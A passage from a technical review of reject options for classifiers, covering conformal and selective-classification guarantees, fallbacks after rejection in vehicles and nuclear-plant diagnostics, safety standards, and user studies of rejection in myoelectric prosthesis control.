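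This guarantee is an average over calibration sets. If 100 hospitals each calibrate the classifier on their own patients, the average error rate can be 5% even if half of them have a rate of 3% and the rest 7%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee limits how many hospitals exceed the allowed error rate. *LEC* (2025) also gives an average guarantee. The guarantee in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) holds only as the calibration set grows without bound, and the paper warns against presenting it as a guarantee for a finite sample.

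### Conformal prediction with prototype distances

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that should contain the true one. It tests each possible label by asking how unusual the input would be if that label were correct. *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning* (2021) describes a nearest-neighbour score for this purpose, which carries over directly to prototypes:

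a(x, y) = (distance to the nearest prototype of class y) / (distance to the nearest prototype of any other class)

The nonconformity score for the winning prototype's label is d+/d−, and a high score means that the label fits badly. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) notes that transforming the scores without changing their order leaves the label sets unchanged. RelSim therefore gives the same sets if its sign is reversed and it is computed for every possible label.

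This example uses the two prototypes at 0 and 12 and nine labelled calibration inputs not used in training. The score uses the true label and plain distances.

| Input | 13 | 1 | 10.5 | 2 | 9 | 3.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | B | A | B | A | B | A | A | B | A |
| Score | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.40 |

To calculate a p-value for a candidate label on a new input, the program counts the calibration scores that are at least as high as the input's score for that label, adds 1 and divides by 10, the number of calibration inputs plus 1. The set contains every label whose p-value exceeds the chosen error rate ε. For an input at 3, label A has a score of 0.33 and a p-value of 0.6, while label B has a score of 3 and a p-value of 0.1.

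| New input | p-value of A | p-value of B | Set at ε = 0.1 | Set at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | A | A |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | A and B | empty |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | A and B | empty |

The p-values here cannot be lower than 0.1, so at ε = 0.05 every prediction set would contain both labels. A designer needs at least 19 calibration inputs to exclude any label at a 5% error rate.

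Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025, *Classification with Reject Option*) turn a two-class conformal predictor into a classifier with a reject option by accepting only prediction sets with a single label. They take a set with both labels to mean that the input is borderline, and an empty set to mean that it is unfamiliar. This interpretation fails when the score is d+/d−, as the inputs at 6 and 1,000 show. The two labels' scores are reciprocals, and both are close to 1 for inputs on the border and for inputs far from all prototypes.

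*Conformal Prediction* (2020) mentions the distance to the average of the candidate class as another possible score. If the score is the distance to that class's prototype, the same nine inputs give only label A at 3, both labels at 6 and an empty set at 1,000, all at ε = 0.1. The score determines which inputs the classifier rejects and why, but it doesn't affect the overall guarantee.

### What a conformal error rate covers

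The guarantee is that the set for a new input omits the true label with probability at most ε. This is an average over all inputs, including those with two labels, and over possible calibration sets. A set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong. If E is the share of empty sets and S the share of sets with one label, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the error rate among single labels as

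(ε − E) / S

If the error rate ε is 5%, no sets are empty and half of the sets contain a single label, 10% of those single labels can be wrong, because all the errors fall on the inputs that the classifier answers. If 3% of the sets are empty and half contain a single label, 4% of the single labels can be wrong. A user can estimate this rate without knowing any true labels by counting the empty and single-label sets, provided that the 5% error rate still holds.

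A stricter version covers the particular calibration set that the designer has. To keep the overall error rate below ε with confidence 1 − δ, the designer runs the predictor at

ε − √( ln(1/δ) / 2h )

where h is the number of calibration inputs. For 5% at 95% confidence, this means running it at 1.1% with 1,000 inputs, and fewer than 600 inputs aren't enough. The limit for single labels then still uses the 5% in its numerator. The published formula has the lower value there, which makes the limit too optimistic.

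A designer can also calibrate each class separately, so that the 5% limit applies to each one. This prevents a low average error rate from hiding a high rate in a rare class, but it needs at least 19 calibration inputs per class. It still doesn't limit errors among answered cases to 5%. If 50 patients have a malignant tumour and only 5 of them get a single label, a 5% error rate over the 50 allows 2.5 errors on average, which is half of the 5. Once the classifier is in use, the designer can't compute the exact error rate among a class's answered cases, because that requires the number of empty sets among patients whose true class is unknown. Assuming there are none gives a cautious limit.

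Geifman and El-Yaniv's method is therefore more relevant when the accepted labels are what matter. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines the two ideas by adding a rejection threshold and targeting the error rate of the label sets for accepted inputs.

Fischer and colleagues warned that the choice of score is critical, and that the formal guarantees usually do not hold for the fast approximations used with prototype models. The version with a separate calibration set keeps the guarantees without retraining for each input, as long as the prototypes stay fixed. If the classifier keeps learning, the designer has to recalibrate it.

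### Inputs unlike the calibration data

All these guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee requires independent draws from one distribution. Conformal prediction requires the slightly weaker condition of exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration and new inputs is equally likely. Geifman and El-Yaniv suggest autonomous driving as an application, but consecutive camera frames aren't independent, and a car whose classifier was calibrated in summer will also drive in snow.

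Even a change in the mix of classes can break the guarantee on accepted labels. At the low threshold in the tumour example, 1.7% of the accepted labels are wrong when 5% of patients have a malignant tumour. If a specialist clinic uses the same classifier and 20% of its patients have a malignant tumour, the rate rises to 3.4%, although the classifier behaves the same on each kind of patient. Class-wise conformal guarantees still hold after this change because they cover each class separately, but not after a change in what the inputs of a class look like.

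An unknown class does more damage, since every label the classifier gives it is wrong. Suppose the classifier accepts 80% of familiar inputs and mislabels 1% of those it accepts, and also accepts 40% of inputs from an unknown class. If the unknown class makes up 5% of the inputs in use, the error rate among accepted inputs rises to 3.5%. This increase can't be detected with a calibration set that lacks such inputs, however large the set is.

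A designer therefore needs a separate test set of unfamiliar inputs to measure what share of them the classifier accepts at the threshold already chosen. It could contain recordings from faulty sensors, objects from outside the task, and a class withheld from training. The designer should report the share for each kind separately, because a pooled figure depends on how many examples of each kind are in the set. The rule of 3/n applies here too, so if the classifier rejects all 300 independent recordings of a certain sensor fault, the designer can claim that it accepts less than 1% of such recordings. The claim doesn't extend to other faults. If the designer tightens the limit on d+ after seeing which inputs the classifier accepted, the next test needs kinds of unfamiliar input that weren't used to choose the new limit.

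## What a control system does after a rejection

When a classifier rejects an input, the rest of the system still has to respond. It can hold the last command, do nothing, stop, hand control to a person or consult another sensor. Rejection makes the system safer only if this fallback does less harm than the withheld labels would have done.

Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 decisions and gets 400 wrong. With a reject option, it withholds 1,000 labels, 300 of which would have been wrong, and 100 errors remain among the other 9,000. The error rate among accepted labels drops from 4% to 1.1%, but the classifier has also withheld 700 correct labels. If each wrong decision carries a loss of W and each rejection a loss of R, the total loss changes from 400W to 100W + 1,000R. Rejection therefore reduces the total loss only if W is more than 3.3 times R.

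Many fallbacks are themselves decisions that can be wrong. Of the 1,000 withheld labels, 30% would have been wrong, so a fallback that is wrong in more than 30% of these cases is worse than using the labels. The system makes 400 errors in total if it uses them, 200 if the fallback is wrong in 100 cases, and 600 if the fallback is wrong in 500. The accuracy-reject curve is the same for both fallbacks because it doesn't count their errors.

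### Omissions and wrong outputs

Engineers of safety-critical systems distinguish between a component that delivers no output (an omission failure) and one that delivers a wrong output. The rest of the system can detect an omission and react to it, but a wrong label looks like a right one. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues propose turning as many wrong outputs as possible into omissions and letting the surrounding system handle them.

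The reported results include the share of errors that rejection removes (75% in the example) and the share of rejections that are true rejects (30%). A reader can calculate the break-even cost ratio for any of these results by dividing 1 by the share of true rejects, which gives 3.3 in the example.

In their experiments with tabular data, Zoppi and colleagues tested how well classifiers could tell normal operation from attacks in network traffic, errors in software services, and air and oil leaks in a metro system. They left some kinds of attack, error and leak out of the training data, so 8% to 20% of the test inputs were unfamiliar. The table shows results for a random forest that rejected an input if its highest class probability was too low or if a second model flagged it as unfamiliar.

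| Task | Errors before | Errors after | Rejected | True rejects, share of rejections | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 12.33% | 2.25% | 24.45% | 41% | 2.4 |
| Metro leaks | 12.57% | 0.10% | 15.25% | 82% | 1.2 |
| Software errors | 6.34% | 1.64% | 16.44% | 29% | 3.5 |

These ratios are averages, and the last rejections can prevent far fewer errors per rejection than the first. On the network data, the probability threshold alone rejected 9.71% of inputs and left 3.90% errors. Adding the second model rejected another 14.74% and removed only 1.65 percentage points of errors, or about one error for every nine extra rejections. If a wrong decision is five times as bad as a rejection, the threshold is worth using without the second model, although the combination still looks good on average.

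A fixed threshold of 0.8 on the highest probability worked badly. On the same network data, it rejected 0.12% of inputs for the random forest but 62.12% for logistic regression, a simpler model. Zoppi and colleagues set the other threshold on validation data to reject about 15% of inputs, and it gave more even results.

For the metro leaks, the second model was a decision tree, which has to learn from examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The paper doesn't explain where the unfamiliar examples came from. If they came from the same oil leak that the main classifier wasn't trained on, the result shows little about leaks that nobody has recorded.

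Zoppi and colleagues rotated, recoloured or added noise to 30% of the photographs they used. With rejection, one network's errors fell from 40.8% to 13.9% of all images and its correct labels fell from 59.2% to 33.7%, so it rejected more than half of the images. None of the classifiers in these experiments was a prototype classifier. The experiments also had no fallback after a rejection, so they measure how many wrong outputs became omissions but not how much harm the omissions would do.

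### When the fallback is dangerous

Doing nothing after a rejection can be harmless, or it can defeat the purpose of the classifier. If a control-room display shows no diagnosis, the operators still have their instruments and procedures. But a firewall that lets rejected traffic through admits every attack in that traffic, including those the classifier would have labelled correctly. Blocking rejected traffic keeps those attacks out, but in the experiment above it would have blocked about a quarter of all traffic.

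Stopping suits railways better than aircraft, as Zoppi and colleagues point out. Railway components exchange messages in fixed cycles, and if one sends nothing for many cycles, the system treats it as faulty and goes into a safe state. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so it has to carry on without the label. A car that brakes hard after every rejection risks being hit from behind. Stopping the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor doesn't end the danger, because the fuel keeps producing heat that the plant has to remove.

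Handing over to a person takes time. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and its classifier starts to reject 60 metres before an obstacle. Braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in 56 metres, so immediate braking just avoids a collision. If the system hands over instead and the driver takes one second to react, only 30 metres remain for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at about 74 km/h. A driver who takes two seconds reaches the obstacle before braking. Handing over is a reasonable fallback only if the classifier rejects early enough, or if the car slows down by itself while it waits for the driver.

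Fischer and her colleagues cite driver assistance as a motivation, but they compared scores and thresholds only on stored data, with no driver or vehicle. How much a rejection matters in a car depends on the task. According to Zoppi and colleagues, a system that reads traffic signs can usually skip a few uncertain images if it recognises the sign in time, while a rejection by a pedestrian detector would probably trigger emergency braking.

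People can also review only a limited number of cases. A hospital that classifies 10,000 patients a year and rejects 1,000 of them must review about four per working day. At the same rejection rate, a camera system that makes ten decisions per second rejects about one every second and reaches 1,000 in 17 minutes. No operator can answer these one by one, so the system can only hand the operator the whole task.

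Consulting another sensor or classifier avoids this limit. For traffic signs, the system could compare the camera image with map data for its position. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues describe a chain of classifiers in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, a 2025 follow-up with the same main title. Each classifier after the first runs only if the previous one rejects. They advise starting with classifiers that make few errors, even if they reject often, and ending with ones that seldom reject. They recommend this design when correct labels are the priority, and an input check when the system can tolerate more rejections.

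Suppose a second classifier labels 600 of the 1,000 rejected inputs and gets 60 of them wrong. Errors rise from 100 to 160 and rejections fall from 1,000 to 400, so there are ten fewer rejections for each extra error. This is worthwhile if an error does less harm than ten rejections. A designer has to measure the second classifier's error rate on rejected inputs, because these are harder than average and its usual error rate is likely to be too low. Running several classifiers in a row also takes time, and the delay may matter more than the label if the system has to react quickly.

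A second sensor helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. If a camera and a radar each reject 10% of inputs independently, they both reject only 1% of inputs. Two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen may both reject nearly the same 10%. Khokhar and colleagues therefore measure how often different classifiers reject the same input, as well as how often they all get it wrong.

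### Rejections that come in runs

An accepted share of 90% doesn't show when the rejections occur. If a system makes ten decisions per second and 1,000 rejections are scattered at random over 10,000 decisions, the longest run is typically about four rejections, or 0.4 seconds. If the same 1,000 rejections come in one run, the system has no label for 100 seconds. Runs are common in practice because consecutive inputs are alike. Low sun, dirt on the lens or an unfamiliar object affects every image until conditions change.

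Holding the last accepted command works for short runs of rejections. Suppose that command was right when it was accepted, and the right command changes with a probability of 2% at each decision. If it never changes back, the held command is still right at the kth rejection in a row with probability 0.98ᵏ. This is 98% at the first rejection, 82% at the tenth and 36% at the fiftieth. In the example of 10,000 decisions, the withheld labels would have been right 70% of the time, so holding is more accurate than acting on those labels for the first 17 rejections in a row and less accurate after that.

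The next table adds the wrong held commands to the 100 errors among accepted inputs. Without a reject option, the system makes 400 errors.

| 1,000 rejections | Wrong held commands | Errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 22 | 122 |
| 100 runs of 10 | 104 | 204 |
| 20 runs of 50 | 377 | 477 |
| 20 runs of 50, with a stop after 17 rejections | 55 | 155 |

The same classifier, accepting the same share of inputs, can therefore cut errors by more than two thirds or make the system worse than it would be without rejection. A time limit on holding removes most of the harm from long runs, but the system then has to stop 20 times, for at least 3.3 seconds each time. Where stopping is unsafe, as in an aircraft or the fast lane of a motorway, the system needs a different second fallback.

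The right limit depends on how fast the situation changes. If the correct command has a 0.2% chance of changing at each decision, holding is better than guessing for 178 rejections, or almost 18 seconds. A limit on consecutive rejections can also fail when the classifier accepts one input in every 18, because each accepted label resets the count. A designer can prevent this by also limiting the share of rejections within a longer period, such as the last minute.

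Smoothing combines several consecutive labels, for instance by a majority vote over the last five. If each label has a 4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the vote is wrong only about 0.06% of the time. But if all five images contain the same misleading reflection, the classifier may get all five wrong, and the vote is no better than a single label. Smoothing also delays the response to a real change, because three of the five labels must be new before the vote changes. At ten labels per second, the third new label arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres in that time. If the program fills the gaps left by rejections with old labels, smoothing amounts to holding and needs the same time limit.

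### "Don't know" in nuclear plants

Designers of diagnostic aids for nuclear plants have worked on rejection since the 1990s. When a pipe breaks or a pump fails, hundreds of instrument readings change, and the operators must work out which accident is developing. Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1994), in *Nuclear power plants transient diagnostics using LVQ or some networks don't know*, argue that a classifier should answer "don't know" to an event outside its knowledge, which requires measuring how close the new data are to its training data. LVQ provides this measure, but the multilayer perceptron, the standard neural network of the time, does not. The nearest stored case can also serve as an explanation for the operators.

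Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995) applied a probabilistic neural network, which compares an input with stored examples, to simulator data for the San Onofre plant in California. The network outputs "don't know" if the input has a low probability under all the events it has learned. They also smoothed the results by combining successive classifications of an event, to make the diagnosis more accurate and consistent.

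The fallback in this case is a trained crew with its own procedures, and the main danger is a wrong diagnosis. Da Silva Junior (2025), in *Otimização por Colônia de Formigas Aplicada ao Problema de Detecção de Acidentes*, warns that labeling an unknown event by its nearest prototype alone could lead the crew to take measures that make the event worse. A "don't know" answer avoids this risk, but the crew still has to find the cause and may lose time if it waited for the program.

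De Souza, Nicolau and Schirru (2024) report the most detailed recent test of a prototype classifier in *PBIL algorithm and PCA Method applied to the Accident Identification Methodology*. They used simulated data for Angra 2, a nuclear plant in Brazil, with one prototype for each of four states: normal operation, loss of coolant, a break in the main feedwater line and a ruptured steam generator tube. Each input has four measurements, including feedwater flow and reactor power, scaled to between 0 and 1.

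An optimisation program searched for the prototypes that labelled the most inputs correctly. Each prototype has a radius of half the distance to the nearest other prototype, and the classifier outputs "don't know" for any input outside every radius. In the example with prototypes at 0 and 12, both radii would be 6, so the classifier would label inputs between −6 and 6 as A and inputs between 6 and 18 as B. The rule rejects distant inputs but accepts a borderline input at 5.9. Like RelSim, it also doesn't account for how widely each class is spread.

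De Souza and colleagues then tested four accidents for which the model had no prototype: a power blackout, a steam line break, isolation of the main steam line, and isolation of the main feedwater line. They compared prototypes from three optimisation programs and added noise of 1%, 2% and 5%. All answers were correct except for the feedwater isolation at 5% noise, which the classifier mistook for a feedwater line break in 14%, 2% or none of the cases, depending on the program. The worst program still had an average accuracy of 98.25%, because the other seven states had no errors.

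The test is much easier than real use. The program chose its prototypes using the same 59 seconds of each known event that it was tested on, so perfect accuracy on the known events is no evidence about new ones. De Souza and colleagues applied the noise to the prototypes instead of the readings, which shifts all distances in the same way for the whole test. A real coolant leak can be larger or smaller than the simulated one, or start at a different power level. One of the four measurements is the flow through the break, which a simulator can calculate but a plant could hardly measure, since nobody knows where a break will occur.

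Da Silva Junior used a similar rule with another optimisation method and reports a considerable margin of error on unknown events under certain conditions. *System Based on Convolutional, Recurrent and Autoencoder Neural Networks for Classification* (dos Santos, 2023) reports that a combination of deep networks gave all "don't know" answers correctly and identified 99.82% of known events. The prototype classifiers worked with different inputs and tests, so these figures don't show that deep networks are better than prototypes for this purpose.

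*Pattern Recognition Techniques for Transient Detection to Enhance Nuclear Reactors' Operational Safety*, by Attieh, Gribok and colleagues, includes eight of the about 36 accidents and other events that US operators have to be able to identify, so a "don't know" may have to cover the rest. Attieh and colleagues recorded each of the eight at three levels of severity and two power levels on a simulator of the Watts Bar plant. They planned to train a separate network for each accident to reject the other seven, and to answer "don't know" when no network found a close match. They also describe an earlier system that consulted another source by checking a network's diagnosis against the state of valves and pumps, but they criticise it for taking too long.

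### What safety standards require

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though no component is broken, such as when a camera system misreads an unusual scene. Manufacturers who follow it look for such situations, reduce the risk from the known ones, and give evidence that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The standard sets no error rate for classifiers and doesn't require a reject option.

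UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to ask the driver to take over when it approaches the limits of its intended conditions, and to keep driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. At 30 metres per second, the car covers 300 metres in that time, so the system has to keep driving without the driver's help long after the first rejection. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or evade by itself.

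In its 2024 guidance on machine learning in aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions a system is designed for and to monitor whether inputs stay within them during operation. Khokhar and colleagues cite a more general document, ISO/IEC TR 24028, for the principle that software based on machine learning should detect abnormal behaviour and move to a secure state. That document is a technical report, so it provides information and sets no binding requirements.

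A limit on d+ can be part of such monitoring but can't replace it. Developers usually define the intended conditions by factors such as weather, speed and type of road. A foggy image may lie close to a prototype even if the system was never meant for fog, and an image of a permitted type of road may lie far from all prototypes because the training data contained too few examples.

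## Measured effects in the control of hand prostheses

Researchers who develop hand prostheses have tested reject options with people performing real-time control tasks. Their experiments show how often wrong and missed decisions occur and how they affect the task.

In a powered hand prosthesis, electrodes can pick up the electrical activity of contracting forearm muscles, which a classifier translates into a movement such as opening the hand or turning the wrist. In a typical set-up, the program analyses the last 160 milliseconds of the signal every 16 milliseconds, so it makes about 62 decisions per second. A wrong label moves the hand the wrong way, and the user has to notice, stop and reverse the movement. When the classifier rejects a signal, the hand normally stays still. Robertson (2019), in *Toward an Enhanced Understanding of Rejection in Pattern Recognition-Based Myoelectric Control*,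 lists the feeling of lost control among the main reasons people give up their prostheses.

### A close relative of the prototype classifier

*Confidence-Based Rejection for Improved Pattern Recognition Myoelectric Control* (Scheme, Hudgins and Englehart, 2013) added a reject option to linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the most common classifier in this field. If all classes are equally common, LDA assigns an input to the class whose average is nearest in Mahalanobis distance. It works like GMLVQ with one prototype per class, except that training doesn't adjust the prototypes or the distance to separate the classes. Its class probabilities have the same form as those of RSLVQ, and the highest one is the certainty score.

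Scheme and colleagues gave each movement its own rejection threshold. People with and without an amputation then used the classifier to steer a cursor to targets on a screen. With rejection, both groups reached more targets, took straighter paths and worked faster for a given difficulty (p < 0.001). This experiment is the most relevant to prototype classifiers of those described here, and the only one in which amputees controlled anything in real time.

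The best thresholds for LDA, found by trial and error, were 0.97 for able-bodied people and 0.90 for amputees. Robertson notes that such high values leave little room for adjustment, because LDA's probabilities jump from low to high. For example, if two class averages are 10 standard deviations apart, the probability rises from 0.5 on the border to 0.97 only 0.35 standard deviations away. Nearly every input then scores above 0.97, whether or not its label is right.

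Rejection doesn't always help. *Validation of a Selective Ensemble-Based Classification Scheme for Myoelectric Control* (Scheme and Englehart, 2013) tested an earlier method that compares movements in pairs and accepts a movement only if it wins every comparison. According to Robertson, the cursor took cleaner paths than without rejection, but overall control wasn't significantly better, probably because the method rejected too much.

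### Seven thresholds compared

Robertson's *Effects of Confidence-Based Rejection on Usability and Error* gives the most detailed comparison of thresholds. It used a support vector machine as the classifier. The 24 participants, none of them amputees, controlled a cursor rather than a physical prosthesis. They turned the wrist to move the cursor up or down, and opened or closed the hand to move it sideways. At each threshold, they had ten seconds to reach each of 48 targets and stay inside it for one second.

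The difficulty of a target, in bits, is

log₂(distance / width + 1)

so a target that is 100 units away and 10 units wide has a difficulty of 3.46 bits. Throughput is the difficulty divided by the time taken. Someone who reaches this target in four seconds achieves 0.86 bits per second. Path efficiency measures how close the cursor's path is to the ideal one.

The next table compares thresholds from 0.50 to 0.80, in steps of 0.05, with no rejection.

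| Measure | Significantly better than no rejection | Best range |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | at every threshold | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| Path efficiency | at every threshold | above 0.70 |
| Leaving the target after entering it | at 0.60 and from 0.70 | above 0.70 |
| Distance needed to stop | from 0.70 | above 0.70 |
| Targets completed | at no single threshold | – |

At a threshold of 0.80, many participants found the cursor sluggish or couldn't get it to start. Its paths were still good, but following them took longer because the classifier rejected too many correct decisions. Someone who looked only at the paths would have set the threshold too high.

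The comparison between thresholds is more reliable than the comparison with no rejection. Everyone completed the targets first without rejection and then with the seven thresholds in random order, so practice may explain part of the improvement over no rejection. In a smaller experiment in Robertson's thesis, ten people used LDA and a support vector machine, each with and without rejection, in random order. Rejection improved path efficiency for both classifiers but didn't significantly raise the throughput of either. With only ten people, the experiment could have missed a real gain in throughput.

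That experiment also showed how a reject option can interact with the rest of a controller. One version of the speed control ignored weak contractions. In one trial, the certainty score passed the threshold after 0.55 seconds, but the cursor didn't move until 0.59 seconds, when the contraction was strong enough for the speed control. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the extra 0.04 seconds.

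### Which errors rejection removed

The computer has no record of which movement a person intends, so Robertson judged each decision by its effect. An error was any movement away from the target, or any movement that began after the cursor had stopped inside it. Without rejection, 18.2% of decisions were errors. Robertson attributed about a third of these to the classifier or to noise and the rest to the user. Most of the user errors occurred when people tried to stop. They probably tensed the opposing muscles instead of relaxing, and the cursor jumped backwards or sideways.

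According to the thesis, thresholds above 0.70 removed nearly two thirds of the errors. Robertson, Englehart and Scheme (2018) report a reduction of about half in what appears to be the same experiment (*Rejection of Systemic and Operator Errors in a Real-Time Myoelectric Control Task*). At thresholds of 0.65 and above, more than half of the rejected decisions were correct, and at 0.80 nearly 60% were. These figures imply that the classifier rejected between a fifth and a third of all decisions at high thresholds.

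A much larger share of the rejected decisions were correct than an earlier analysis of stored data had suggested. People make sample contractions cleanly and deliberately, but when steering a cursor they hurry, stop and change direction. An accuracy-reject curve drawn from sample contractions can therefore greatly understate how many correct decisions a threshold rejects in use.

The improvement with rejection came from filtering the participants' commands rather than from participants learning to avoid errors, since the error rate before filtering was much the same at nearly all thresholds. Participants with previous experience worked faster than the others but made about as many errors.

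Errors were also only weakly related to speed. The total error rate had a correlation of −0.87 with path efficiency but only −0.18 with throughput. For errors attributed to the classifier or noise, the correlation with throughput was −0.39. A lower error rate among accepted decisions is therefore weak evidence that people can do the task better.

The best thresholds give a rough idea of how much worse a wrong movement is than a rejection. Compared with a correct decision, a rejection loses one step and a wrong movement loses two, because the cursor also has to come back. Counting only steps, b is 0.5, and Chow's rule would accept any label with a probability of at least 0.5. The best thresholds were between 0.60 and 0.75, which would make a wrong movement 2.5 to 4 times as bad as a rejection. A ratio above 2 is plausible, since people need time to notice and correct a wrong movement. But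 the calculation assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate during the task, although it was trained on clean sample contractions.

### A score based on distances to class centres

Another experiment in the thesis used a certainty score that resembles RelSim. It takes the distance dₖ from the input to the centre of each movement class, using a separate matrix for each class, and computes

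C = (1/dₖ⁴) / Σ (1/dⱼ⁴)

where k is the chosen movement and the sum runs over all movements. The program withheld the movement if C was below 0.50. A different kind of model, a support vector regressor, chose the movement, so only the score comes from distances to stored points.

With four movements, distances of 2, 3, 4 and 4 give a score of 0.76, and the program accepts the movement. Distances of 2, 2.2, 3 and 3 give 0.48, and it rejects the movement as ambiguous. But distances of 20, 30, 40 and 40 also give 0.76, because the score depends only on their ratios. Each class has its own matrix, so the score, like RelSim in LGMLVQ, does not reliably protect against unfamiliar inputs.

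Twelve able-bodied people did the task with this reject option and twelve others did it without, so the order of the tests can't explain the difference. Both groups moved a hidden cursor along a channel and out through a gap, then steered it to a target once it became visible.

| Measure | Without rejection | With rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Time per completed trial | 6.65 s | 5.27 s |
| Throughput | 0.42 bits/s | 0.52 bits/s |
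| Path efficiency | 85% | 99% |
| Trials completed | 34% | 57% |

Most of the gain in completed trials came after the cursor appeared. While it was visible, people completed 99% of their attempts with rejection and 64% without it. While it was hidden, they completed 58% with rejection and 52% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Many participants said they had counted to time their movements while the cursor was hidden, and rejection apparently did little to improve their timing.

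Robertson expected rejection to make learning harder, because it hides some of the effects of a person's contractions. The two groups did not differ measurably in learning the control. But among the twelve people with rejection, those with more rejections tended to be worse at telling an artificial disturbance from their own error (r = 0.64). Frequent rejection may have made learning harder, or people with less consistent contractions may have had more rejections in the first place.

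### Changing from one movement to another

Training data usually contain steady contractions, or ones that build up from rest. In use, people also go directly from one movement to another, and the muscle signals in between may match neither movement. Raghu, MacIsaac and Scheme (2023), in *Decision-change Informed Rejection Improves Robustness in Pattern Recognition-based Myoelectric Control*, recorded 43 able-bodied people making all 42 transitions between six movements and rest. A hand-tracking sensor showed when each transition began and ended. They ran the classifiers on the recordings afterwards, so participants could not react to a wrong label.

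One study compared eight existing and two new methods for cleaning up a stream of labels, using three classifiers (LDA, a support vector machine and an LSTM, which is a neural network that takes earlier inputs into account). A majority vote over nine decisions made the labels steadier but had little effect on a troublesome kind of error, in which the classifier outputs a third movement during a transition between two others. For example, the prosthetic hand might briefly open when a person changes from closing it to turning the wrist. Rejection reduced these errors by replacing the third movement with no movement.

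The more successful of the two new methods changes the threshold over time. When the label changes, the threshold jumps to 0.989 and then falls according to

θ = 0.4 + 0.589 · exp(−n / 30)

where n is the number of decisions since the last change. After half a second the threshold is about 0.61, and after a full second it is about 0.47. The program is therefore strict while the labels are changing and lenient once they are stable. With the LSTM, this method produced significantly fewer third movements than all but one of the other combinations.

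Rejection slows the hand's response. If the classifier assigns a new movement a constant probability of 0.75, the program rejects it for about a quarter of a second, even if the label is right. If the label keeps changing, each change resets the threshold and the hand may not move at all. Robertson cites evidence that delays longer than 100 to 125 milliseconds make a prosthesis progressively harder to control, though that figure applies to a constant delay, not one that occurs only after a change. Raghu and colleagues mention earlier findings that users prefer too much rejection to a fast response, but they say only a test with users can settle how to balance the two.

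LDA gained the least from the new methods because it often assigned high probabilities to wrong labels. A prototype classifier that uses Conf could have the same problem, since its probabilities have the same form. Bao, Zaidi and colleagues (2022), in *CNN Confidence Estimation for Rejection-based Hand Gesture Classification in Myoelectric Control*, addressed the problem for a neural network by learning a new score from examples of right and wrong labels. The score is a weighted sum of the class probabilities, sorted from highest to lowest, with weights chosen to separate right labels from wrong ones. Bao and colleagues report that this score indicated correctness better than the highest probability did, and that the choice of threshold mattered less. They used public recordings and an online test with four healthy people.

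The summary measure adds the share of correct labels accepted to the share of wrong labels rejected and subtracts 1. A classifier that accepts 90% of correct labels and rejects half of the wrong ones scores 0.4. If 10% of the labels are wrong, it rejects 9 correct labels and 5 wrong ones per 100 decisions, so rejection is worthwhile if an error is at least 2.8 times as harmful as a rejection. If only 1% are wrong, the score is still 0.4, but an error has to be about 21 times as harmful. A designer therefore can't use this measure to choose a threshold without also knowing the original error rate.

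### Gestures the classifier never learned

Prosthesis users also make movements that they don't intend as commands. Robertson argues that rejection lets a classifier cope with unfamiliar movements without extra training data. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because participants were not asked to perform gestures the classifier hadn't learned, and class probabilities can be high far from the training data. The contractions people made to stop the cursor were the closest to unfamiliar movements, since the sample contractions only increased in strength. Rejection reduced backward jumps at every threshold and sideways jumps at thresholds above 0.55.

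Raghu and colleagues tested a more direct method for recognising unfamiliar inputs. It draws a boundary around the training data for each class and rejects inputs outside all the boundaries. While people held a movement, this method had the lowest rate of wrong movements of all the methods. But the total error rate, which also counts known movements that produce no response, rose by more than 40%. Known movements in continuous use differed so much from the training contractions that the method rejected many of them as outliers.

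These recordings contained no unlearned gestures either, so they show the method's drawbacks but not how well it detects such gestures. A limit on d+ could fail in the same way if a designer sets it from clean sample contractions. The held-out inputs used to set the limit should come from continuous use, including changes of movement and different arm positions.

### What carries over to other control tasks

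Designers can't reuse a threshold from one system in another, but they can reuse the method of choosing it. For cursor tasks of the same general kind, the best value was 0.97 for LDA with able-bodied people and 0.60 to 0.75 for the support vector machine, while pilot tests of the distance score led to 0.50. A designer can use stored data to narrow the range, but should then have people perform the task at several thresholds in random order, including a condition without rejection, and measure speed as well as errors.

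Other applications may also lack a harmless fallback. In these tasks, the target remained available while the cursor stood still, and the user could see the problem and try again at once. The situation is similar for a robot arm that can stop safely while an operator watches, but not for a moving car, so the estimate that an error is 2.5 to 4 times as bad as a rejection does not apply to driving.

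Robertson cites work in which people who did better in virtual tasks also controlled physical prostheses better, which makes it more likely that the gains are real. But moving a cursor doesn't carry the risk of dropping something, as using a prosthesis does. If someone is holding a glass, a false "open" command drops it, while a rejected "open" command only delays putting it down. A false "close" command might do no harm. With separate thresholds for each movement, which Scheme and colleagues used, a designer can require more certainty before the hand opens than before it closes, though the right setting also depends on what the hand is holding.

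## Failures after deployment

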